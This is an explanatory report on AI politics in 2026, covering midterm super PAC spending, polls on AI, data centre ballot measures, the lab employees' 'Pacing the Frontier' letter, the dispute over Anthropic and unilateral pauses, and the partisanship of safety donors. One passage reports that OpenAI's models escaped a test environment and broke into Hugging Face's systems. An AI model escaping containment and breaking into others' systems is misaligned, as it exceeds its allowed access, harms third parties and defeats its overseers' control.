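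Backing candidates in safe races inflates a group's win rate in any year. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had supported losing candidates. Safe contests made up 61% of the races that crypto and AI groups together entered but took only 18% of their money, so the groups look much more successful when measured by the share of races won than by the share of money spent on winners.

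Spending in safe seats can still influence Congress. Members may be grateful for help they did not need, or worried about losing it, and either could affect a later vote on AI. That influence would show up in members' actions in Congress rather than in election results.

Some of the attacks may have mattered, because White listed the races of Gomez, Flint and Feely as too close to call on the morning after the election. Guardrails Alliance therefore has a better claim to have affected results than its allies at Tomorrow Together, although a race can also go uncalled because the count is slow. The national swing against Republicans cannot explain the defeat of Gomez, a Democrat, but one race is too little evidence to credit the advertising. Husted's defeat in Ohio is weak evidence of either group's influence, because the crypto industry spent more than $64 million on his side and many other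 groups were trying to beat him.

### Did voters care about AI?

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5% of respondents named them as their most important issue. Both results can be accurate, because an issue can be a major factor in someone's vote without being the most important one.

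People can call many issues a major factor, but they can name only one as the most important. A voter who blames a new data centre nearby for a higher electricity bill could tell one poll that the cost of living is the most important issue and another that data centres are a major factor. If 1,000 people had answered both polls in line with the published results, about 560 would have called AI and data centres a major factor, and fewer than five would have named them as the most important issue.

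The exit poll result probably exaggerates the importance of AI, because asking people about a subject in the news prompts them to say they care about it. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't show how many of the 56% were thinking of extinction, their jobs or data centre construction. The Times/Siena result understates AI's importance, because an issue can influence a vote without being the voter's top concern. Together, the polls suggest that AI added to other grievances and that very few people voted on it alone. Voters had also ranked AI low among their concerns in an earlier survey.

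In *The AI Election* (2026), the advocacy group Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. Spending on these advertisements was estimated at $60 million. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight argued that so many campaigns would not have paid for this message unless their tests had shown that it worked. The spending is good evidence that campaigns believed in the message, but the group wants Democrats to keep using it and wrote its analysis before the election results were known.

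### Data centres and catastrophic risk

The clearest votes on AI were on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, 40 of which went against the industry. Almost 20 were in Ohio. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter, while those in Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on large data centre companies that want tax breaks. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

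These results show strong opposition in the places that voted, but they were not a random sample of the country. A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents have organised against a project, so a national vote would probably have been closer.

The measures also don't show that voters feared a catastrophe, because people object to data centres over electricity prices, tax breaks and changes to their towns. Most of the advertisements that Tech Oversight studied linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, though some candidates did warn about AI's dangers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) likewise credited opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races.

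Data centre bans and AI safety laws also have different effects. A town's ban on data centres does not make a company test its models for dangerous abilities, and California's SB 53 does not stop anyone from building a data centre. A company facing a local ban can also build elsewhere. Someone who fears superintelligence might welcome a national limit on computing power but not object to a particular data centre in Ohio. Bores, for instance, did not support a moratorium on data centres.

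Safety groups can still benefit from the anger. Politicians who have campaigned against technology companies may find it easier to vote for safety rules, whatever their reasons. But they may prefer rules about electricity bills and taxes, and decide they have done enough once those pass.

### Allies with different aims

Safety groups and populists both opposed Leading the Future. In North Carolina, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout, whom Leading the Future had helped win her primary. One advertisement in that race attacked her for having an AI super PAC's support, which may make other candidates more reluctant to accept such help. Guardrails Alliance also received money from safety-minded employees at AI companies, another link between safety groups and populists.

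Public First and the populist groups disagree about Republicans. Public First needs some of them, because Trump can veto a federal AI law and the Democrats' House majority is well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. But the populist groups concentrated on defeating Republicans, and they want the Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry. The difference showed in Nebraska, where Public First supported Ricketts in his primary and a later advertisement attacked him for backing tax giveaways to Meta.

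They also disagree about money. Guardrails Alliance said its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic". If it succeeds, it could also hurt Public First, whose largest known donor is Anthropic. Voters who come to distrust money from AI companies may not make an exception for a company that asks for regulation.

### Plans for 2028

Leading the Future called its work "a multi-cycle effort" and said that "2028 will show who actually cares". It has more than $20 million to start with, but its donors may want a different approach. OpenAI's president is one of the largest donors, and in October Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

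Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Brad Carson, its co-founder, said, "We showed our might." The group intends to stay involved in elections, though neither remark shows whether it will keep spending on Republicans after so many of them lost. Guardrails Alliance plans to keep attacking candidates who take the industry's money. Tech Oversight urged Democrats to give up Silicon Valley fundraisers and warned that breaking their promises on technology would lose them votes in 2028.

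## Calls from inside the labs for a slowdown, and the split over Anthropic, 2026

In July 2026, while the super PACs were spending on the primaries, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build ways of slowing AI down. By mid-September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for slower progress. At the end of November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, accused effective altruists of coordinating the campaign for a slowdown. People in the safety community were arguing over whether anyone who feared AI should work for Anthropic.

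### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A week later, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, known as thezvi, reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

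The signatories wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research. Progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Society might need "the option to buy time", but competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development.

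The AI workers wanted to be able to slow down later, with a neutral body to check that every company was doing so, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, shows 1,134 names on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The list later passed 1,300 names. An early count found 546 signatories at Anthropic, about 10% of its staff, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what most lab employees think, but it is better evidence of their leaders' views, because Dario Amodei signed it along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies.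 Of the large American labs, only Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

The letter's cautious wording let people with very different views sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". A colleague who signed as viemccoy promised accelerationist followers to fight any permanent pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the letter too soft. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models that hack other companies or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity was necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

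### What the lab chiefs promised

Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The best-known safety departures of 2024 had been from OpenAI, so Coxon's was more awkward for Anthropic, which presented itself as the careful company. Amodei told the television interviewer Anderson Cooper that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Soares, posting as So8res (2026), wrote in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Coxon disavowed that account almost immediately.

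OpenAI and Amodei published plans a few days apart that month, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) compared them. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support international rules on when development "should slow or stop", even if those rules held back its own models. Sam Altman added that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with office badges and company laptops, and OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed. A White House accord on superintelligence then recommended similar steps for the whole industry, less than a year after Trump's advisers had accused the safety lobby of fearmongering.

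Amodei went further in an essay on 30 November, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described as a sequel to the one in September. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted him as writing that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people want. No incident had prompted the delay.

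| | What they asked of governments | What they promised to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lab employees, July | Support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI | Nothing |
| OpenAI, September | National safety requirements, shared tests, incident reporting and compatible international rules | Admit outside evaluators and work with other labs, with or without government support |
| Amodei, September | Joint control of the pace of AI by democratic governments and industry, and safety talks with China alongside export controls | Admit outside evaluators |
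| Amodei, November | A law requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, with limits on the speed of development | Delay pretraining by at least six weeks, hold back general release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve, and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research |

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and its competitors had not stopped. The two assessments measure different things, since the delay could erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI without much changing the date when some company builds a dangerous system.

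The group also disagreed with Amodei about how much time the world needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answered that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead over China, so the United States would need an international agreement. Lifland wanted American labs to pause research first, to show China that they were serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations failed.

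In October the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill was more modest than Amodei's essays. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, said some ideas in the September essay were too new to put into legal language, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz objected that the bill would override so much state law that passing nothing might be as good. Cimino's explanation accounts for the missing limits on speed but not for the preemption of state laws, which Anthropic had said in February it would accept only in exchange for stronger federal safeguards.

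### Who opposed a coordinated slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the most prominent opponent among the lab chiefs, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter. ABC News reported that some technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

Other opponents worried that a slowdown would help less careful competitors, especially in China. Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, wrote in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that safety measures require money and time, which only a company with a lead can spare. If the leaders paused, he argued, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker said this had not affected his views.

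This is a good argument against one company stopping alone, and Amodei uses a version of it. It does not apply to the July letter, whose signatories wanted a way for competitors to slow down together. The difficulty is verifying a joint slowdown when much of the work happens inside private data centres. China and the United States would each have to trust that the other's labs had slowed down.

A third group feared concentration of power. Matthew Petti argued in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence was making AI less transparent and more consolidated. David Sacks had said much the same in August, when he warned against an approval system. Someone has to enforce a slowdown, and five companies are easier to supervise than 500. Embedded evaluators would let more outsiders see what happens inside the labs but would not increase the number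 of labs.

Critics aimed the charge of self-interest mainly at Anthropic. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, had argued in June that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gave it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to challenge the government (*Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*). After the September statements, other commentators suggested that the labs were exaggerating the danger to raise their share prices or get competitors banned.

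Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many effective altruists read, replied to them in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. He also pointed out that the executives giving these warnings had given them before they had companies to promote.

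Alexander's evidence that the fear is genuine is convincing. Opinion surveys are weaker evidence of how large the risk is, because answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a 2022 survey by the same research group, AI Impacts, the typical estimate was 5% under one wording and 10% under another. Even if the fear is sincere, a particular rule could still benefit Anthropic. A slowdown that bound every company would tend to keep them in their current order, which favors whoever is ahead. A delay that binds only Anthropic gives its competitors a chance to overtake it, so the November announcement is some evidence against a purely commercial motive, though a small delay is also an easy way to look responsible.

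### The Stanford Review's allegation

On 29 October the Stanford Review published *INVESTIGATION: How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). Wang alleged "a premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. He wrote that they had used the Hugging Face incident, the letter and Coxon's resignation to gain "inordinate influence" over the debate.

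His evidence consists largely of connections:

- **Organisers.** Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, gave the letter organisational support.
- **Past jobs.** Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at an effective altruist conference in 2016. Hedley was a director of Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025 and advises the Forecasting Research Institute. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist.
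- **Funders.** Longview had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Coefficient Giving provides most of the Forecasting Research Institute's money. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn.
- **Donations.** In April Adler gave to Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC in the Public First network that supported Alex Bores.
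- **Politicians.** Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Jay Obernolte introduced a revised bill on frontier AI the same day. Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's campaign contributors for 2025 and 2026 and first among Obernolte's.

The organisers called the two non-profits independent, and they were independent of the labs. But a major early investor in Anthropic helps to fund one of them, and a leader of the other has spent years around effective altruist organisations.

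But several of the links are weak. The Future Fund collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley joined Longview. Wang traces Adler's donation back to Anthropic through Public First, but Anthropic barred the use of its February gift in federal elections. OpenSecrets's contributor rankings combine donations from a company's employees and its PAC, because federal law does not let companies give directly to candidates. Obernolte is also an unlikely ally for a conspiracy of safety groups, which had helped organise opposition to his June proposal for a three-year block on state laws about AI models.

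The organisers clearly coordinated. More than 1,100 people had signed by the evening of the first day, so somebody had probably circulated the text beforehand. Anthropic had also published research in June on the need for tools to pace AI. But petition organisers normally collect signatures before they publish, and advocates of every cause use news events to press for laws they already wanted.

Establishing that the effort was "premeditated" would require evidence such as messages showing that the organisers had arranged Coxon's resignation or agreed in advance to present separate campaigns as spontaneous. Shared employers and funders don't prove either, and they don't explain why OpenAI endorsed the letter after its leaders had spent much of the previous two years fighting some of the same groups. Wang also misdescribed the letter as calling on the government to slow AI development, when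 it asked for the means to do so later.

### Scott Alexander's case against stopping alone

The safety community was in fact badly divided over what to do. Alexander gave the dispute its vocabulary in "Against SURA", a post on the forum LessWrong that drew a wave of replies in early November. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, which has three parts:

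- companies that take alignment seriously must stop building frontier AI, whatever their competitors do
- employees who take it seriously should quit those companies, even if they work on safety
- countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries go on racing

Alexander preferred a global pause, which he called Plan A, but doubted that it would happen. He wanted the world to be ready for Plan C, his name for the alternatives without a global pause. In the version of Plan C that drew the most criticism, the responsible companies stay ahead for as long as possible. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, they pause together, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before less careful competitors catch up.

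In his view, SURA sacrifices Plan C for a slightly better chance of Plan A. If everyone who cares about alignment leaves Anthropic, the race continues with fewer such people in it. He compared this with asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reprints these comparisons.

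The disagreement depends on how much difference a careful lab makes. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the careful lab wins the race and 40% if a careless one does, and that a global pause removes the risk. If the chance of a pause is 10% while the careful lab keeps racing, the overall risk is 18%. Quitting would be better only if it raised the chance of a pause above 55%, and some resignations are unlikely to raise it that much.

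If building superintelligence is very dangerous whoever does it, the risk might be 80% with the careful lab in the race and 90% without it. With a 10% chance of a pause, the overall risk if the lab stays is 72%, and quitting would be better if it raised the chance of a pause above 20%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why two people who both fear AI and both want a pause can give a young engineer opposite advice about a job at Anthropic.

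### The replies to Alexander

Mowshowitz thought Alexander's best point was that Plan A might fail and that many good outcomes would then depend on Plan C. But he thought the two plans conflicted less than Alexander supposed, because a public resignation might both make a global pause more likely and push the remaining labs to be more careful.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objected that few people were defending anything as extreme as SURA. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he described a company that stops its capabilities research on its own terms, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes the research if competitors don't follow. Such a company would give up some of its lead but keep competing. Alexander had suggested that companies could promise to pause if others did. Irving thought this was harder than it sounded, because each company would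 have to act on ambiguous signs of what its competitors were doing.

Anthropic's November delay resembled Irving's proposal in that the company chose the terms itself and had reportedly moved researchers to safety work. But it set the date for resuming in advance, regardless of what other companies did, so the delay put little pressure on them to respond.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, another critic, writing as CA23 (2026), doubted that Plan C would work. CA23 inferred from Anthropic's conduct that the company meant to race to the most capable AI it could control, use up its lead on alignment research, and then "gamble on a pivotal act", meaning one decisive use of AI to secure the future. But CA23 thought the lead would probably be less than a month. Amodei's remark that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart gives this some support. If making superintelligence safe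 takes years, as the AI Futures Project believes, even a few months would not be enough.

CA23 also said in Anthropic's favor that its models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways, that its commercial success gives it influence over policy, and that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Amodei rejects the description of Anthropic's strategy as a race to finish a safe system before careless competitors finish a dangerous one. He wrote that Anthropic was supposed to set an example that others would copy, which he calls a "race to the top". When a candidate chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei would ask the candidate to tell the companies they had turned down. He said those companies then became much more interested in the practice. The embedded evaluators are a better example because outsiders can see that OpenAI made the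 same commitment. Amodei conceded that the method works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field, which leaves much of CA23's criticism unanswered.

Vitalik Buterin, whose 2021 gift made him one of the largest donors to AI safety, objected on principle. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) argued that Plan C and open accelerationism both amount in practice to saying that we are the good guys, so we should build powerful AI before the bad guys do. He reminded Alexander of his older essay urging people to prefer weapons that work better for the side that is right, such as honest debate. A race for superintelligence, Vitalik argued, works equally well for anyone who believes they are good. Alexander answered that he had put a mutual pause first and a pause among the careful companies second, and that he had never thought people whose bargaining failed should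 "unilaterally surrender".

Ben Pace's own comparison was a country in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to seize power first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace thought the government should stop both. His comparison includes a danger that Alexander's examples leave out, since Ukraine's army does not endanger all of humanity by existing. But Pace assumes a government able to stop both groups, and Alexander's argument is about what to do if no government will.

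Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, thought the people around her worried too much about stopping AI for too long. She wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the harm from too much regulation was "minuscule" compared with the harm from too little. She argued that a halt need not be permanent, because the world was unlikely to forget such a useful technology. She also disagreed with colleagues who thought the public would be hard to control once roused and was better left alone.

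Her argument about regulation is persuasive to anyone who accepts her view of the danger. It is less persuasive against Alexander's objection that a halt in one country or company would not stop the others. The local votes against data centres in November suggest that the public would need little encouragement to oppose AI companies, though fear of a catastrophe may not be the reason.

Soares was less certain than many of Anthropic's critics that working there is wrong. He was unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology more safely than others would, but he thought that anyone who does so has a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He found Amodei evasive by that standard. When Cooper asked whether AI could really kill everyone, Amodei had turned to Coxon's resignation, and he came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong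 was "not all that high".

### How much the safety groups depend on Anthropic

The quarrel is also about money and friends. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that by late October Anthropic had filed an S-1, the document a company must submit to American regulators before selling shares to the public. Early investors and employees can sell their shares or give them away much more easily once the shares trade on a stock exchange.

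Some of those early investors, including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are also among the main funders of AI safety. Anthropic's employees have become donors too, and the company funds Public First Action.

Funding for safety groups could therefore rise and fall with Anthropic's value. If a donor owned $1 billion of its shares and planned to give half of them to such groups, a strict law that cut the share price by 30% would cost the groups $150 million. Even if the donor threatens no one, a director who has to pay 20 salaries next year may decide to criticise a different company.

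A slowdown that binds all the labs might preserve or even strengthen Anthropic's position. If Anthropic stopped alone, or its best researchers quit, its shares would probably lose much of their value. Donors who hold those shares therefore have a financial reason to prefer Plan C to SURA, alongside any other reasons they have. This doesn't make Alexander's argument wrong, but it is a reason to be wary of judging the argument by how many well-funded organisations agree with it.

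Staff also move between AI safety organizations and AI companies. Joe Carlsmith, who had led the Open Philanthropy team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, followed Holden Karnofsky to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He explained the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). People who may want a job at a company, or have friends and former colleagues there, can find it hard to judge that company harshly even if they own no shares.

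So far these ties have not silenced criticism. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which Tallinn helps fund, had a public exchange with Amodei during the dispute over the draft bill. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methods behind Anthropic's report on the risks of its own systems. Such open disagreement is good evidence that the company does not control the groups, but it doesn't show which criticisms people decided not to publish or which projects never found a funder. Donors could reduce the problem by disclosing what they own, or by selling shares and placing the money in funds whose grants do not depend on the value of Anthropic's shares.

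## What donations, votes and polls show about partisanship

The charge that the AI safety movement is allied with the left combines four claims: its people give money to Democrats, its staff come from Democratic administrations, its policies are Democratic, and its supporters are Democrats. Donation records largely support the claim about money, although the movement's political groups have also spent millions on Republicans. Anthropic hired senior Biden officials, but labs and safety groups have also hired Republicans. The claim about policy is mostly wrong, because the main disputes have divided both parties. Effective altruists lean strongly left, but most voters in both parties want safety rules for AI.

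### The largest donors

Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's largest funder, is also one of the Democratic Party's largest donors. He gave $51 million in the 2024 election cycle. Meyers's *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors* ranked him second among donors to Democrats, behind Michael Bloomberg. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, lists $46.9 million from Moskovitz to Future Forward, a super PAC that supported Joe Biden and then Kamala Harris. It also lists $6 million to Priorities USA Action and $3.5 million to Senate Majority PAC, both Democratic groups.

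Moskovitz held these views before AI became a political issue. Mount (2016) reported his pledge in *Facebook’s Co-Founder Just Pledged $20 Million to Defeat Donald Trump*, six months before Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI. His campaign gifts therefore don't show that he funds AI safety work to help Democrats. Still, a Republican official advised by a think tank that Moskovitz funds has reason to consider his politics.

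Jaan Tallinn's politics are harder to check because he is Estonian, and American law bars foreign citizens from giving to US campaigns unless they are permanent residents.

The totals also depend on who counts as part of the movement. Elon Musk gave more than $291 million to Republicans in the 2024 cycle, nearly six times what Moskovitz gave. Musk was an early donor to the Future of Life Institute and supported California's SB 1047. Few people in AI safety would now count him as an ally, since he runs a competing lab that stayed out of the July 2026 letter on pacing AI. But including him among "people worried about AI" changes which party comes out ahead.

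### Anthropic's leaders and staff

In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* added up gifts from the company's chief executive, board members and investors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given about $214,000, or roughly 0.1% of the total. Much more came from Moskovitz and from Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder, who joined Anthropic's board in May 2025 after giving Democrats more than $20 million. The article also names Sam Bankman-Fried among the backers, although FTX's administrators had sold its Anthropic shares the year before and he had also secretly funded Republicans.

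Even so, Amodei himself clearly prefers Democrats. He endorsed Harris in 2024 and has given to Biden, Hillary Clinton and the Democratic National Committee. His largest gift, $1 million in May 2026, went to the Public First super PAC, which can support either party. By the end of September, that PAC had passed $4.05 million to the network's Democratic arm (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026) and $300,000 to its Republican arm (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026).

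Anthropic's employees give in much the same way. Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page of its campaign finance tracker, lists $5.29 million in gifts from the company's leaders and staff. About $780,000 went directly to seven candidates, all Democrats. Another $890,000 went to super PACs that back only Democrats, and $105,000 went to Public First's Republican arm. The remaining $3.5 million went to committees that can support both parties. Democrats therefore received 94% of the money given to one side. Jan Leike, the largest individual donor to the Republican arm, gave $100,000 to it and $100,000 to the Democratic arm.

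The tracker covers only candidates and committees connected with the fight over AI, so it misses gifts that employees made to either party for other reasons. About 60% of the money for candidates went to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who wrote state AI safety laws and were running for seats that Democrats were almost certain to hold. Those gifts could put an ally on AI in Congress but could hardly help Democrats win control of it.

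The donors are also a small minority of the staff. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, an average of over $12,500 per donor. That implies about 70 donors at a company with several thousand employees.

Some donors give because of a particular policy. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract, gave at least half of the roughly $19,000 that Wiener received from the lab's employees. He told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that one of his concerns was that no law required labs to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government, which a Republican could also have promised to fix.

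### How they compare with other technology workers

Technology workers generally favour Democrats. In the races that Transformer tracks, 93% of the money Google employees gave to candidates went to Democrats. *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, by Pardes and Burke, found that in an earlier midterm campaign, probably 2022, 15% of political donations from employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republicans, a larger share than in the two previous cycles. Anthropic's staff may be somewhat more Democratic than their peers, but most of their preference for Democrats is what one would expect of engineers in San Francisco.

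OpenAI's staff donated to the same side as Anthropic's staff, not the side backed by their own president, Greg Brockman. Mission Local found that 16 OpenAI employees had given Bores a total of $86,000 and 17 had given Wiener a total of $93,000, while none had matched Brockman's support for the other side.

Anthropic's company PAC divides its donations between the parties much more evenly than the company's employees do. When AnthroPAC launched in April 2026, The Hill reported that some Trump-aligned figures doubted it would give to both parties. By 1 December it had given $104,000 to Republican candidates and $94,250 to Democrats, going by the recipients listed in Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026). It had also given $15,000 to each of the four committees that run the parties' House and Senate campaigns.

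AnthroPAC's largest recipient was James Risch, a Republican senator from Idaho. It also supported Zoe Lofgren, the California Democrat who opposed SB 1047, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who proposed blocking state laws on AI models. Companies usually seek access to lawmakers by giving to both parties, so the even split is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes. It does show that the company wants access to both parties.

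The Democratic tilt in Public First's spending comes from a single race. By 1 December its Democratic arm had spent $18.5 million and its Republican arm $7.9 million, a split of 70% to 30%. But $13.2 million of the Democratic total went to support Bores in a primary against other Democrats. Excluding that race, the network spent about $5.3 million on the Democratic side, less than it spent on the Republican side.

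| Donor or group | What the figures cover | Democrats | Republicans | Both parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees | $780,000 to candidates in AI-related races | 100% | 0% | |
| Google employees | $274,000 to candidates in AI-related races | 93% | 7% | |
| AnthroPAC | $198,000 to candidates | 48% | 52% | |
| Public First's party super PACs | $26.4 million of election spending | 70% | 30% | |
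| The same, without the Bores race | $13.2 million of election spending | 40% | 60% | |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million to two super PAC networks in 2025 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

### Donors on the industry's side

The largest industry donors favor Republicans, but less uniformly than Moskovitz favors Democrats. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC, in 2025 and $25 million to Leading the Future, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Their gift to MAGA Inc. was nearly five times the total of the gifts Transformer listed from Anthropic's leaders and staff.

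Massoglia reports that the other backers of Leading the Future have, as a group, supported both parties. In the 2024 cycle, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $70 million to crypto super PACs, which supported candidates of both parties, and $7 million to a pro-Trump group. Joe Lonsdale gave $1 million to Musk's pro-Trump super PAC, while Ron Conway supported Harris.

Sam Altman's political giving has shifted with the party in power. He gave six-figure sums to help Biden and Senate Democrats in 2020. In October 2024 he gave the legal maximum to the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, and after the election he gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia also gave $1 million each. A week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, another company Altman co-founded, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million. In 2025 Altman supported several more Republicans and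 also gave to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who has proposed AI regulation.

Altman's gifts suggest a company leader seeking influence with whoever holds power. Moskovitz kept supporting Democrats after they lost in 2016, so he seems more likely to have given out of conviction. This difference helps explain why the White House saw safety donors as opponents but could work with Altman, even though he had given more to Democrats than Amodei had.

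The Democratic money on the safety side is not large by the standards of American politics either. According to a newspaper analysis that Fortune cited, Republican-leaning donors gave $880 million in the first half of 2026 and Democratic-leaning donors gave $290 million.

Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4), had supplied about 94% of the Republican arm's money and 74% of the Democratic arm's by the end of September, but it does not name its donors. Knowing who they are could change how partisan the network's donors appear, because those willing to be named gave nearly all their money to the Democratic side.

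### Former officials at the labs and safety groups

A former Trump official, speaking anonymously, told the Washington Examiner that Anthropic was "a safe haven for Biden officials". The newspaper named two former Biden officials at the company. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, leads its national security policy. Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic aide, is its head of beneficial deployments, responsible for putting Claude to socially useful work. Benjamin Merkel, one of Anthropic's registered lobbyists, also worked in the Biden White House.

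Republicans hold important posts in the field too:

- Jared Powell, another Anthropic lobbyist, was chief of staff to a Republican member of the House.
- Jason Van Beek, who runs government affairs at the Future of Life Institute, worked for John Thune, now the Senate Republican leader.
- Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, is a Republican campaign strategist.
- Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, leads Public First's Republican arm, according to Citation Needed.
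- Dean Ball, a former adviser in Trump's White House, was about to join OpenAI in mid-2026.

These are only examples, and nobody has published a full list of staff by party. Chhabra and Kelly held more senior government positions than Powell, so the claim about staff has some support for Anthropic in 2025. This is partly because frontier AI became a major government concern during Biden's presidency, from 2021 to 2025, so most officials who had worked on it and were looking for jobs in 2025 had worked for him.

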